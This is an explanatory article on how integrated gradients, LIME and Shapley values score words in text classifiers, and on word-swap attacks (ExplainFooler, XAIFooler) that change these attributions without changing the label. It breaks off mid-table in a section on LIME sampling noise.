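# Fooling Shapley-value and LIME explanations of language models by changing the input text

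## How do integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values score the words of a text?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a passage of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, "World" or "Sports" for a news item, or safe or unsafe for a request to a chatbot. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why the model labelled a particular review negative. Explanation methods try to explain one prediction at a time. Each method takes the model and one input and computes an attribution, which is a list with one importance score per word. A word's score is positive if the word pushed the model towards the label and negative if it pushed the model away from it.

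*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example of how such a list can reveal a problem that a classifier's accuracy does not. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of unseen posts right. The scores for one post showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data set.

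This kind of reading works only if the scores stay about the same when nothing of substance in the text changes. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) tested this for text classifiers. Both found that swapping a few words for near-synonyms can rearrange the scores without changing the label. Both mainly tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and related models, all of which are small and old by 2026 standards.

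The explanation methods have outlasted the models. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) still used LIME and SHAP as baselines for finding the words that make a prompt unsafe. On one test set, LIME reached an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms, out of 100) of about 32 and SHAP about 46, compared with about 80 for the paper's own model, which was trained for the task. GPT-4o-mini chose the "correct" words, so the scores measure agreement with its choices, and the paper's model had the advantage of training on the same kind of labels.

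### From words to numbers

A classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding function then replaces each token with a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers. The rest of the network turns these vectors into one output score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. In the notation of Ivankay and colleagues, the text $s$ becomes a matrix $X = E(s)$, the network $f$ maps $X$ to the label scores, and the full classifier is $F(s) = f(E(s))$. An attribution $A(s, F, l)$ is a list of numbers for the label $l$, one for each token of $s$.

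Readers think in words, so a word split into pieces needs a single score. Sinha and colleagues tried averaging the pieces' scores and tried keeping the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. They chose the second method because scores with opposite signs partly cancel out in an average.

The arithmetic of all three methods fits on a text of two words. Suppose that a review reads "dreadful, awful", and that the model represents each word by a single number for how negative it is: 1.00 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The model outputs the larger of the two,

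$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2),$$

and labels the review negative if the output exceeds 0.5. The baseline, which stands for the absence of any word, is (0, 0).

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model is the rate at which its output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. It is a natural first measure of an input's importance, but it can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

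Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the whole way from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on the straight line between the baseline and the text. The method averages the slope of the output with respect to input $i$ along this line, then multiplies the average by the change in input $i$ from the baseline to the text. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the text and on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

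In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which was more strongly non-linear. Completeness provides a way to check the approximation, because if the scores do not add up to roughly the right total, the sum needs more points.

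Applying the formula to text requires two further decisions. The inputs are embedding vectors, so the formula gives one score per embedding dimension, and researchers usually add up these scores for each token. The baseline is also harder to choose than for images, where a black image works. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector. It corresponds to no real word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero would represent a word with no importance. Sinha and colleagues instead used the embedding of the padding token, a filler already in the model's vocabulary, and approximated the integral with 50 steps.

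IG's attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG splits the credit evenly. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, because only that input differs from its baseline value. Neither result is an error, so any test of whether an attribution has changed has to hold the baseline fixed.

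For the two-word review, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99) passes through points such as (0.50, 0.495). The first number is larger all along the line, so the slope is 1 for the first word and 0 for the second. The IG attribution is therefore (1.00 × 1, 0.99 × 0) = (1.00, 0), which gives all the credit to "dreadful" and none to "awful".

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, uses no gradients and needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to imitate the model near one input with something simple enough to read. For text it works as follows:

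1. Write the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Changing a one to a zero means deleting that word.
2. Draw at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. Repeat this $N$ times to get $N$ shortened texts.
3. Run the classifier on every shortened text and record the probability that it gives to the label of interest.
4. Give each shortened text a weight that falls with its distance from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the cosine distance for text and the width $\sigma$ is a setting.
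5. Fit a linear model $g$ that uses at most $K$ words, so as to keep the weighted squared error small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the shortened text $z$, and the coefficients of $g$ are the importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues give a running time for $N$ = 5,000 samples. Sinha and colleagues used 500 samples in their attack experiments, where LIME had to run again for every candidate text.

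The two-word review has four deletion patterns. The model outputs 1.00 with both words present, 1.00 with only the first, 0.99 with only the second, and 0 with neither. If all four patterns have equal weight, a word's LIME coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. This gives 1.00 − 0.495 = 0.505 for the first word and 0.995 − 0.50 = 0.495 for the second. LIME therefore splits the credit almost evenly between the two words, whereas IG assigned all of it to one.

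The equal weights are a simplification, since LIME gives more weight to patterns near the full text. With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single deletion and 0.1 for the empty text, the scores shrink to 0.208 and 0.198, but the gap between them stays at 0.01. Random sampling is more likely than the weighting to reverse such a close ranking. If 500 equally weighted samples contain 130 copies of "awful" alone, 120 of "dreadful" alone, and 125 each of the full and empty texts, "awful" ranks first without any change to the text.

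The fitted line also only approximates the model, and the procedure does not require its prediction for the full review to match the model's output. In the equal-weight case, the line's constant term is 0.2475, so it predicts 1.2475 for the full review, while the model outputs 1.00.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that with many samples, LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the gradient, so LIME finds the features that matter. They also showed that bad parameter settings can make it miss important ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) extends the analysis to text and gives a closed formula for the coefficients in the limit of many samples. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives both LIME and gradient explanations for a simple classifier built on attention (the mechanism by which a transformer weighs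 its tokens against each other) and finds them quite different, so the agreement proved for linear models may not hold for modern networks.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The third method comes from economics. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Let the participants arrive one at a time, credit each with the increase that their arrival brings, and average over every possible order of arrival. For a text the participants are words and the proceeds are the model's output. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and the text has $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

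$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all words. The bracket holds the difference that word $i$ makes when the words in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those words come first.

Two words can be added in two orders. If "dreadful" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and "awful" then adds nothing. If "awful" is added first, it raises the output to 0.99, and "dreadful" adds the last 0.01. Averaging each word's contributions over the two orders gives (1.00 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505 for "dreadful" and (0 + 0.99)/2 = 0.495 for "awful". The equal-weight LIME fit gives the same scores.

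That agreement does not generally hold for longer texts. For example, a model might output 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/3, by symmetry. A linear fit over all eight deletion patterns with equal weights gives each word 1/4, and these scores add up to 3/4, not to the model's output of 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights would repair this. They introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of ways to estimate Shapley values for model inputs, and its general-purpose member, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different weighting. A pattern that keeps $|z'|$ of $M$ words gets the weight

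$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

In a ten-word text, a pattern that keeps one or nine words has a weight of 0.1, while a pattern that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full texts have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. When every pattern is included, regression with these weights returns the Shapley values, but regression with LIME's heuristic weights does not.

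Ordinary texts have too many patterns to include them all. The news items that Ivankay and colleagues tested average 45 words, and 45 words have about 35 trillion subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features. Kernel SHAP therefore samples patterns, as LIME does, so its output is an estimate with sampling error.

Lundberg and Lee also gave a theoretical reason to prefer Shapley values. They argued that only one set of additive scores has three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, dispute the proof. Crediting each feature by its contribution in a single fixed arrival order would also satisfy the three properties but give different scores.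 Requiring interchangeable features to receive equal scores rules out such schemes.

Their larger objection concerns $v(S)$. A classifier always needs a complete input, so someone has to choose what replaces an absent word. Lundberg and Lee define the value as the model's expected output given the words that are present, and then approximate it. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to substitute a baseline value. The two methods can give very different scores. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input $x$, yet the expected-output version gives $x$ half of the credit, because the unusual values of $x$ and $y$ always occur together in the data. The baseline version gives $x$ no credit. The two-word calculation above uses the baseline version.

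### Why integrated gradients belongs to the same family

IG's formula is a Shapley formula, although IG is the only one of the three methods that uses gradients. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the division rule to quantities that vary continuously, such as the amount of a service that each customer uses. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that IG corresponds to this Aumann-Shapley rule, and Sarpong and Commey compare the two formulas and find them identical.

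Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection between Shapley values and IG using a square, for a text of two words. The baseline is at one corner and the input is at the opposite corner, with one direction for each word. The ordinary Shapley value averages over the two routes along the edges, where one word switches on completely before the other begins. IG follows the diagonal, where both words increase together. The two methods can be linked by splitting each word's change into many small steps, treating each step as a separate participant, and averaging over all orders of the steps. As the steps get smaller, the random routes get closer to the diagonal, and for a smooth model the summed Shapley scores of each word's steps approach that word's IG score.

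For the two-word review, this happens slowly. Cutting each move in half raises the first word's share only from 0.505 to about 0.507. The share approaches 1 when the steps are so fine that a typical route strays from the diagonal by less than the small gap between the two words.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, the mirror case of a maximum. At the input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to the smaller number, while the Shapley value splits it in half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people how much of a prize each of three men had earned. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won five dollars, one for each correct answer by the best man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT,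 an older attribution method. The comparison did not include IG, which would give all five dollars to the first man if the baseline were zero. The result is evidence about how people like to share credit, but it has little bearing on which scores best describe a neural network.

More practically, Shapley values and IG respond differently to small changes in the input. With a fixed baseline, a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between model outputs, so it changes gradually if the outputs do. IG depends on the output's slopes, which can change abruptly even where the output changes gradually. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) makes this precise using Lipschitz continuity, which means that the change in a result never exceeds some fixed multiple of the change in the input. IG is Lipschitz continuous if the model's gradient is, but it may not be if the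 model contains a maximum or a ReLU (a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero).

### What an explanation attack does

An explanation attack exploits this kind of sensitivity on purpose. The model stays as it is, and so does the explanation method. The attacker changes only the input text, within limits meant to preserve its meaning, and looks for the version that keeps the predicted label and moves the attribution furthest. (Other attacks tamper with the model itself.) Ivankay and colleagues write the goal as

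$$s_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; d\big[A(\tilde s, F, l),\, A(s, F, l)\big]$$

subject to the condition that $F$ predicts the same label for $\tilde s$ as for $s$. Here $s$ is the original text, $\tilde s$ ranges over the permitted altered texts, and $d$ is some measure of distance between two attributions. An ordinary adversarial example has the opposite aim, since its purpose is to change the label.

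One of their examples is a news item that begins "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location". The attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and, later in the text, "romania" to "rumania". The classifier's probability for the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new IG scores was −0.07, about what one would expect from two unrelated lists. The rules require the label to stay the same but allow its probability to change.

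Suppose an attacker replaces both words of the two-word review with near-synonyms whose numbers are 0.99 and 1.00. The output is still exactly 1.00 and the label is still "negative". IG now gives (0, 1.00), because the second number is the larger one all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley values and the coefficients of the equal-weight LIME fit both become (0.495, 0.505).

The input moved a straight-line distance of about 0.014, and the IG scores moved about 1.41, a hundred times as far. If the two numbers had differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the IG scores would have moved a thousand times as far as the input. This ratio has no fixed upper limit, which is the failure that the theorem allows for. The Shapley scores moved exactly as far as the input did.

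This example deliberately uses an extreme model, for which IG has a sharp corner exactly at the input being attacked. A real classifier has thousands of such components or smoother ones, and real words have fixed embeddings, so an attacker can't shift them by 0.01 at will. Experiments are needed to measure how often real synonyms cross this kind of boundary.

### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

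Attack studies report their results with several measures, all of which compare the score at each position in the original text with the score at the same position in the changed one. This is why Ivankay and colleagues allow replacements but forbid insertions and deletions. The symbols $a$ and $b$ denote the attributions for the original and changed texts.

Pearson correlation measures whether scores that are above average in one list are above average in the other, in proportion:

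$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (the reverse pattern). Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, so it depends on the order of the words, not on how far apart their scores are. L2 distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$, and depends on the size of the scores. Top-k overlap is the number of words among the $k$ most important in both lists, divided by $k$.

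For the two-word review, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −1 for all three methods because each ranking has reversed, and top-1 overlap is 0. Only L2 distance differs between the methods. It is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for IG and √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014 for the Shapley values and LIME.

With two words, Pearson correlation can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if the two scores are equal. Adding a third word that the model ignores makes the measures give different results. All three methods give this word a score of 0, before and after the swap.

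| Measure | IG, two words | Shapley and LIME, two words | IG, plus an ignored word | Shapley and LIME, plus an ignored word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.999 |
| Spearman rank correlation | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 distance | 1.41 | 0.014 | 1.41 | 0.014 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Tied words share the average of their ranks.) The scores in the last column have hardly changed, as Pearson correlation and L2 distance reflect. Spearman correlation still falls to 0.5 and top-1 overlap to 0, because two words with nearly equal scores have swapped ranks. A low rank correlation alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether credit has really shifted between words or words with nearly equal scores have just changed order.

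Published figures also depend on smaller measurement choices. Sinha and colleagues set negative Spearman values to 0 before averaging, so a complete reversal counts the same as no correlation, and they compare the top 50% of words by absolute score. They also rescale every LIME attribution to length 1 so that its overall size doesn't affect the L2 distance. Ivankay and colleagues use Pearson correlation to guide their attack. They also report Spearman correlation, Kendall's rank correlation (which counts the pairs of words whose order agrees) and the overlap of the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words. Later work on LIME adds rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list.

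## How does a word-swap attack on integrated gradients and LIME work?

Explanation attacks on text grew out of work on images. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that two pictures can look the same to a person and get the same label, yet have very different explanations. An attacker can change every pixel of a picture by an invisible amount, but a reader can see any word swap. Sinha and colleagues therefore adapted TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong label. Their version, ExplainFooler, searches for swaps that change the attribution but not the label.

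### The search, step by step

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how much the classifier's output changes. Rank the words by this leave-one-out effect, largest first.
2. Take the highest-ranked word not yet tried and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a synonym embedding. Ordinary word embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which puts "good" near "bad". This one pulls synonyms together and pushes opposites apart.
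3. Put each neighbour into the text and discard the result if it breaks one of the rules below.
4. Run the classifier on the remaining candidates and discard any that get a different label.
5. Compute an attribution for each surviving candidate and its distance from the original attribution.
6. For each number of changed words, keep the candidate with the largest distance. Stop when half of the words have changed.

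The rules are meant to preserve meaning and grammar. The search never changes the same word twice and skips stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word and lie within a set distance of it in the synonym embedding. The whole text must also stay close to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. Sinha and colleagues describe this threshold as a "maximum" cosine similarity of 0.5. They presumably mean a minimum, since a maximum would reject the texts closest in meaning to the original.

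Ranking words by leave-one-out effect suits TextFooler because changing the most influential words is the quickest way to flip a label. It suits an explanation attack less clearly, because that attack fails if the label flips. The ranking also makes the attack start with the words that probably score highest in the original explanation.

The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate that passes the filters needs its own explanation. In a 20-word text, the attack may change up to ten words and try up to 50 neighbours for each. If all 500 candidates passed, LIME with 500 samples would need 250,000 runs of the classifier, and IG with 50 steps would need 25,000 gradient computations.

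The search generates candidates without using the explanation. In QData's *TextAttack-Fragile-Interpretations* (2021), the code that accompanies the paper, one program generates all the candidates for a given model and data set, and a second then computes their IG or LIME explanations. ExplainFooler is therefore closer to picking the worst case from a fixed pool than to searching for progressively worse explanations. An attacker who checked the attribution after each swap and built on the most damaging one might find texts outside this pool, so the published results are a conservative estimate of what such swaps can do.

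The change chosen at each level also doesn't have to build on the one before. For a review calling a film "a charming and often affecting journey", the chosen one-word change replaced "charming" with "alluring". The chosen two-word change replaced "charming" with the misspelling "beautifull" and "affecting" with "afflicted".

### Two ways to choose the worst candidate

Sinha and colleagues tried two measures of distance for step 5, one of which is the L2 distance between the two lists of scores. They describe no rescaling of the IG scores like the one they apply to LIME's, so a change in the scores' overall size counts as a change in the explanation. Suppose three words have IG scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a swap halves all three, the L2 distance is about 0.34, although the words keep their order and their shares of the credit. If a swap exchanges the second and third scores instead, the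 distance is only about 0.28. Because of IG's completeness property, the scores tend to shrink when the model becomes less confident. A text can therefore score well on the L2 objective for IG merely by making the model less confident.

The other measure is new for text, though Ghorbani and colleagues' work on images inspired it. The location of mass (LOM) treats the importance scores as weights placed along the sentence and finds their balance point:

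$$\mathrm{LOM}(I) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} t\, i_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} i_t}$$

Here $i_t$ is the score of the token at position $t$, and $n$ is the number of tokens, including the special markers the model adds at the start and end. The attack searches for the candidate with the largest shift, $\Delta\mathrm{LOM} = |\mathrm{LOM}(I_1) - \mathrm{LOM}(I_2)|$.

Take four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Counting starts at 0, so the location of mass is

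$$\frac{0 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.1}{1.0} = 1.7.$$

If a word swap changes the scores to 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the balance point moves to 1.3, a shift of 0.4. The L2 distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

The location of mass is a single balance point, so it can stay the same even when the scores change a lot. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and the scores 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 both balance at 1.5, although the two most important tokens in the first set are the two least important in the second.

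Location of mass can also change greatly when the scores barely change. The formula divides by the sum of the importance scores, which can be close to zero because, unlike physical weights, scores can be negative. Suppose that three tokens have scores of 0.50, −0.20 and −0.29. The sum is 0.01, and the location of mass is −0.78/0.01 = −78, far outside the text. If the last score changes from −0.29 to −0.31, the sum becomes −0.01 and the location becomes −0.82/−0.01 = 82. The location has shifted by 160 positions in a three-token text, although the L2 distance is only 0.02 and the tokens' order of importance is unchanged. An attack guided by location of mass could choose this candidate over one that had rearranged the explanation. Using absolute values in the formula would reduce the shift to about 0.02.

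This near-cancellation becomes more likely as the attack weakens a prediction. Suppose IG explains the probability of the label, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.5 on the baseline input. If the attack lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.57, the sum of the scores falls from about 0.48 to about 0.07, so the same small error in one score moves the balance point much further.

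### "A sometimes tedious film"

Those two confidence values come from one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, in which DistilBERT (a smaller, faster version of BERT) classified a short negative review. The attack used IG and location of mass.

| Words changed | Text | Confidence in "negative" | Shift in location of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
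| 2 | a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3 | a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The label stays "negative" throughout, so all three altered texts count as valid. The first swap causes almost all of the shift in the explanation but barely affects the model's confidence. The next two swaps move the balance point by only another 0.13 of a position, while the confidence falls by 0.40. By the third swap the model is close to labeling the review positive, so a change in the explanation is less surprising then than at the first swap.

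The example swaps three of its four words, which is also more than the limit of one half. It fits the limit only if the full stop and the two markers count as words, which makes three out of seven.

More swaps do not always move the balance point further. For another SST-2 review, "it's slow very, very slow", the shift on DistilBERT rose from 0.25 after one swap to 1.61 after four. On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more extensive pre-training, it fell from 0.78 to 0.39.

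### Models, data and the random baseline

The experiments used three data sets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative), AG News (news items in four categories), and IMDB (full-length film reviews). Sinha and colleagues took the first 500 texts from each but planned to use only 100 IMDB reviews for LIME. LIME took too long on these longer texts, so they reported IMDB rank correlations only for IG.

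An early version of the work, from April 2021, covered only DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Sinha and colleagues later added a BERT model with adversarial training, meaning it was trained partly on texts designed to fool it, to see whether a model that resists label attacks also has more stable explanations. They made these texts by running TextFooler on 10,000 training examples each from AG News and IMDB, and on the whole SST-2 training set.

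A baseline picks candidates at random, ignoring both distance measures. Any word swap will change an explanation somewhat, so the attacker's gain from selecting the worst candidate is the gap between the attack's results and the baseline's.

### What the attack achieved

The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and new attributions when at most 10% of the words had changed. In each cell, the first number is for the L2 version of the attack and the second is for random choice. Lower values mean the explanation changed more.

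| Explanation method and data | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, SST-2 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| IG, AG News | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.63 |
| IG, IMDB | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| LIME, SST-2 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| LIME, AG News | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.72 |

For DistilBERT on SST-2, the attack lowered the IG correlation from 1 (perfect agreement) to 0.65. Random swaps alone lowered it to 0.80, and deliberate selection accounts for the remaining drop of 0.15. Randomly swapping 10% to 20% of the words gave a correlation of 0.64, so selection lowered the correlation about as much as changing an extra tenth of the words.

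The abstract's main result is that rank correlation drops by more than 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change. This holds for most of the table, though the attack on DistilBERT's IG explanations on AG News produced a drop of only 19%. Random swaps alone produced a drop of 20% in the DistilBERT example and 27% for the adversarially trained BERT. The attack's own contribution beyond random swaps is therefore smaller, and it varies much more, from 0.02 for DistilBERT on IMDB to 0.25 for the adversarially trained BERT on AG News, both with IG. The tables give no margins of error, so the smallest of these gaps may be due to chance.

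Location of mass was usually the weaker objective. For DistilBERT on SST-2, it reduced the IG correlation only to 0.78, hardly better than random choice. This fits the weaknesses of the formula, but they can't fully explain the results, because location of mass did better than L2 distance for RoBERTa on AG News (0.68 against 0.73).

Correlations fell further as more words changed. For DistilBERT on SST-2, when 40% to 50% of the words had changed, the correlation was 0.31 for the attack on IG and 0.47 for random choice. Part of this decline may come from short sentences entering the comparison. One swap in an eight-word sentence changes 12.5% of the words, so the group with at most 10% changed can include only longer sentences. A few changed scores can disturb the word rankings more in short sentences, which is why Sinha and colleagues left out the very shortest texts.

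Sinha and colleagues also set negative correlations to zero before averaging, arguing that a negative value "does not make sense" when comparing ranks and would drag down the average. If one text has a correlation of 0.8 and another −0.4, the true average is 0.2 but the clipped average is 0.4, so clipping makes explanations look more stable than they were. It also raises the average correlation between unrelated rankings above zero, to 0.25 for a text of four words (averaged over all 24 possible orders) and about 0.09 for a text of 20 words. The lowest IG value on SST-2, 0.14 for the adversarially trained BERT with 40% to 50% of the words changed, is therefore not far from what two unrelated explanations would give.

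### Confidence and fluency

The "tedious film" example suggests an objection to all of these results. Perhaps the explanations changed because the model was losing confidence in its label, in which case they would be right to change. Sinha and colleagues reported the average confidence after each number of swaps. These are the figures for SST-2, and those for the other two data sets are within 0.02 of them:

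| Words changed | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| One | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Three | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Four | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The RoBERTa results are the best evidence that explanations can change a good deal without a drop in confidence. The model's average confidence did not change, yet its IG correlation on SST-2 fell to 0.64, practically the same as DistilBERT's. Falling confidence may still add to the effect in DistilBERT.

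The altered texts read less naturally than the originals. Sinha and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a language model as uncertain as it actually is at each point of the text. Lower values mean more predictable and usually more fluent text. They used a small GPT-2 model. In each cell below, the first number is the average for all candidates and the second is for those that the L2 objective selected:

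| Data | Original texts | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 131 | 353 / 287 | 273 / 249 | 389 / 238 |
| AG News | 76 | 359 / 241 | 275 / 195 | 352 / 229 |
| IMDB | 39 | 102 / 65 | 101 / 64 | 85 / 65 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the selected texts are more fluent than the average candidate. The comparison with the original texts matters more for whether a reader might notice the attack, and the selected texts have 1.6 to 3.2 times the perplexity of the originals. It is unclear why the selected texts are more fluent than average, since neither objective takes fluency into account. One reason may be that the average over all candidates gives more weight to texts for which the search found many candidates, while selection keeps only one per level.

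The results from a grammar checker were milder. On SST-2, the number of errors in the selected texts differed from the number in the originals by an average of 0.5 to 0.8. Neither test checks whether a text still means the same thing.

### The adversarially trained BERT

Adversarial training did not stabilise the IG explanations. With at most 10% of the words changed, the adversarially trained BERT had the lowest IG correlation on all three data sets, even though its confidence changed less than DistilBERT's. Its correlations were also the lowest under random swaps, so its IG scores appear sensitive to rewording in general.

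A plausible reason is that adversarial training rewards a model for labeling altered texts correctly, but not for relying on the same words to do so. A model could learn to switch from one clue to another when a synonym replaces the first. Its attribution would then change even though its label stayed the same. Whether the model or the explanation method is at fault is a separate question.

The experiment can't establish that adversarial training caused the instability, because Sinha and colleagues report no results for an ordinary BERT of the same size. DistilBERT is smaller and RoBERTa was pre-trained differently, and either difference could contribute to the gap. The LIME results are less consistent. The adversarially trained BERT again had the lowest correlation on SST-2, but on AG News its correlation of 0.70 under the L2 attack was the highest of the three models.

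### Top-50% overlap and the LIME results

Top-50% overlap ignores changes of order within the top half or the bottom half of the words, and two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average. For IG and DistilBERT on SST-2, with at most 10% of the words changed, the overlap was 0.77 under the L2 attack and 0.81 under random swaps. The attack therefore lowered overlap by only 0.04 more than random swaps did, compared with 0.15 for rank correlation. Sinha and colleagues extended the claim of a drop of more than 20% to top-k overlap when they published the paper in November 2021, but random swaps produce most of this drop too.

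The corresponding LIME figures for SST-2 are missing from the September 2021 preprint, which prints the same table for both LIME's rank correlations and its top-50% overlaps. The numbers are almost certainly rank correlations, because some are as low as 0.20, while the IG overlaps on the same data never fall below 0.56. The table of IG overlaps on AG News may have a similar problem, since some of its numbers are as low as 0.19, which would be remarkably low for an overlap.

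LIME's overlaps on AG News do not have this problem, and they show very little effect from the attack. With at most 10% of the words changed, the overlap for DistilBERT was 0.62 under the L2 attack and 0.66 under random swaps. The figures were 0.60 and 0.61 for RoBERTa, and 0.56 and 0.55 for the adversarially trained BERT. LIME's rank correlations on AG News are similar, and for RoBERTa with 30% to 40% of the words changed, random swaps lowered the correlation further (to 0.36) than the L2 attack did (to 0.51). If LIME's scores are stable enough to compare, an attack that selects the most damaging candidate should not do so much less damage than random choice. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how much LIME's random sampling alone, with only 500 samples, changes the scores.

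## How much of a changed LIME explanation is sampling noise?

LIME draws its shortened texts at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. An experiment that swaps some words and runs LIME again therefore measures both the effect of the new words and this random variation. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation separately. They then built the XAIFooler attack to test whether word swaps could change explanations by more than the random variation does.

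### LIME on unchanged texts

Burger and colleagues call this variation inherent instability. They used a Twitter data set for classifying gender bias, a set of symptom descriptions with 21 possible diagnoses, and IMDB film reviews. They trained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on each data set. They then ran LIME on unchanged texts with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples, and compared each explanation with one made using the default of 5,000 samples.

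| Data | Average length | Mean similarity | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
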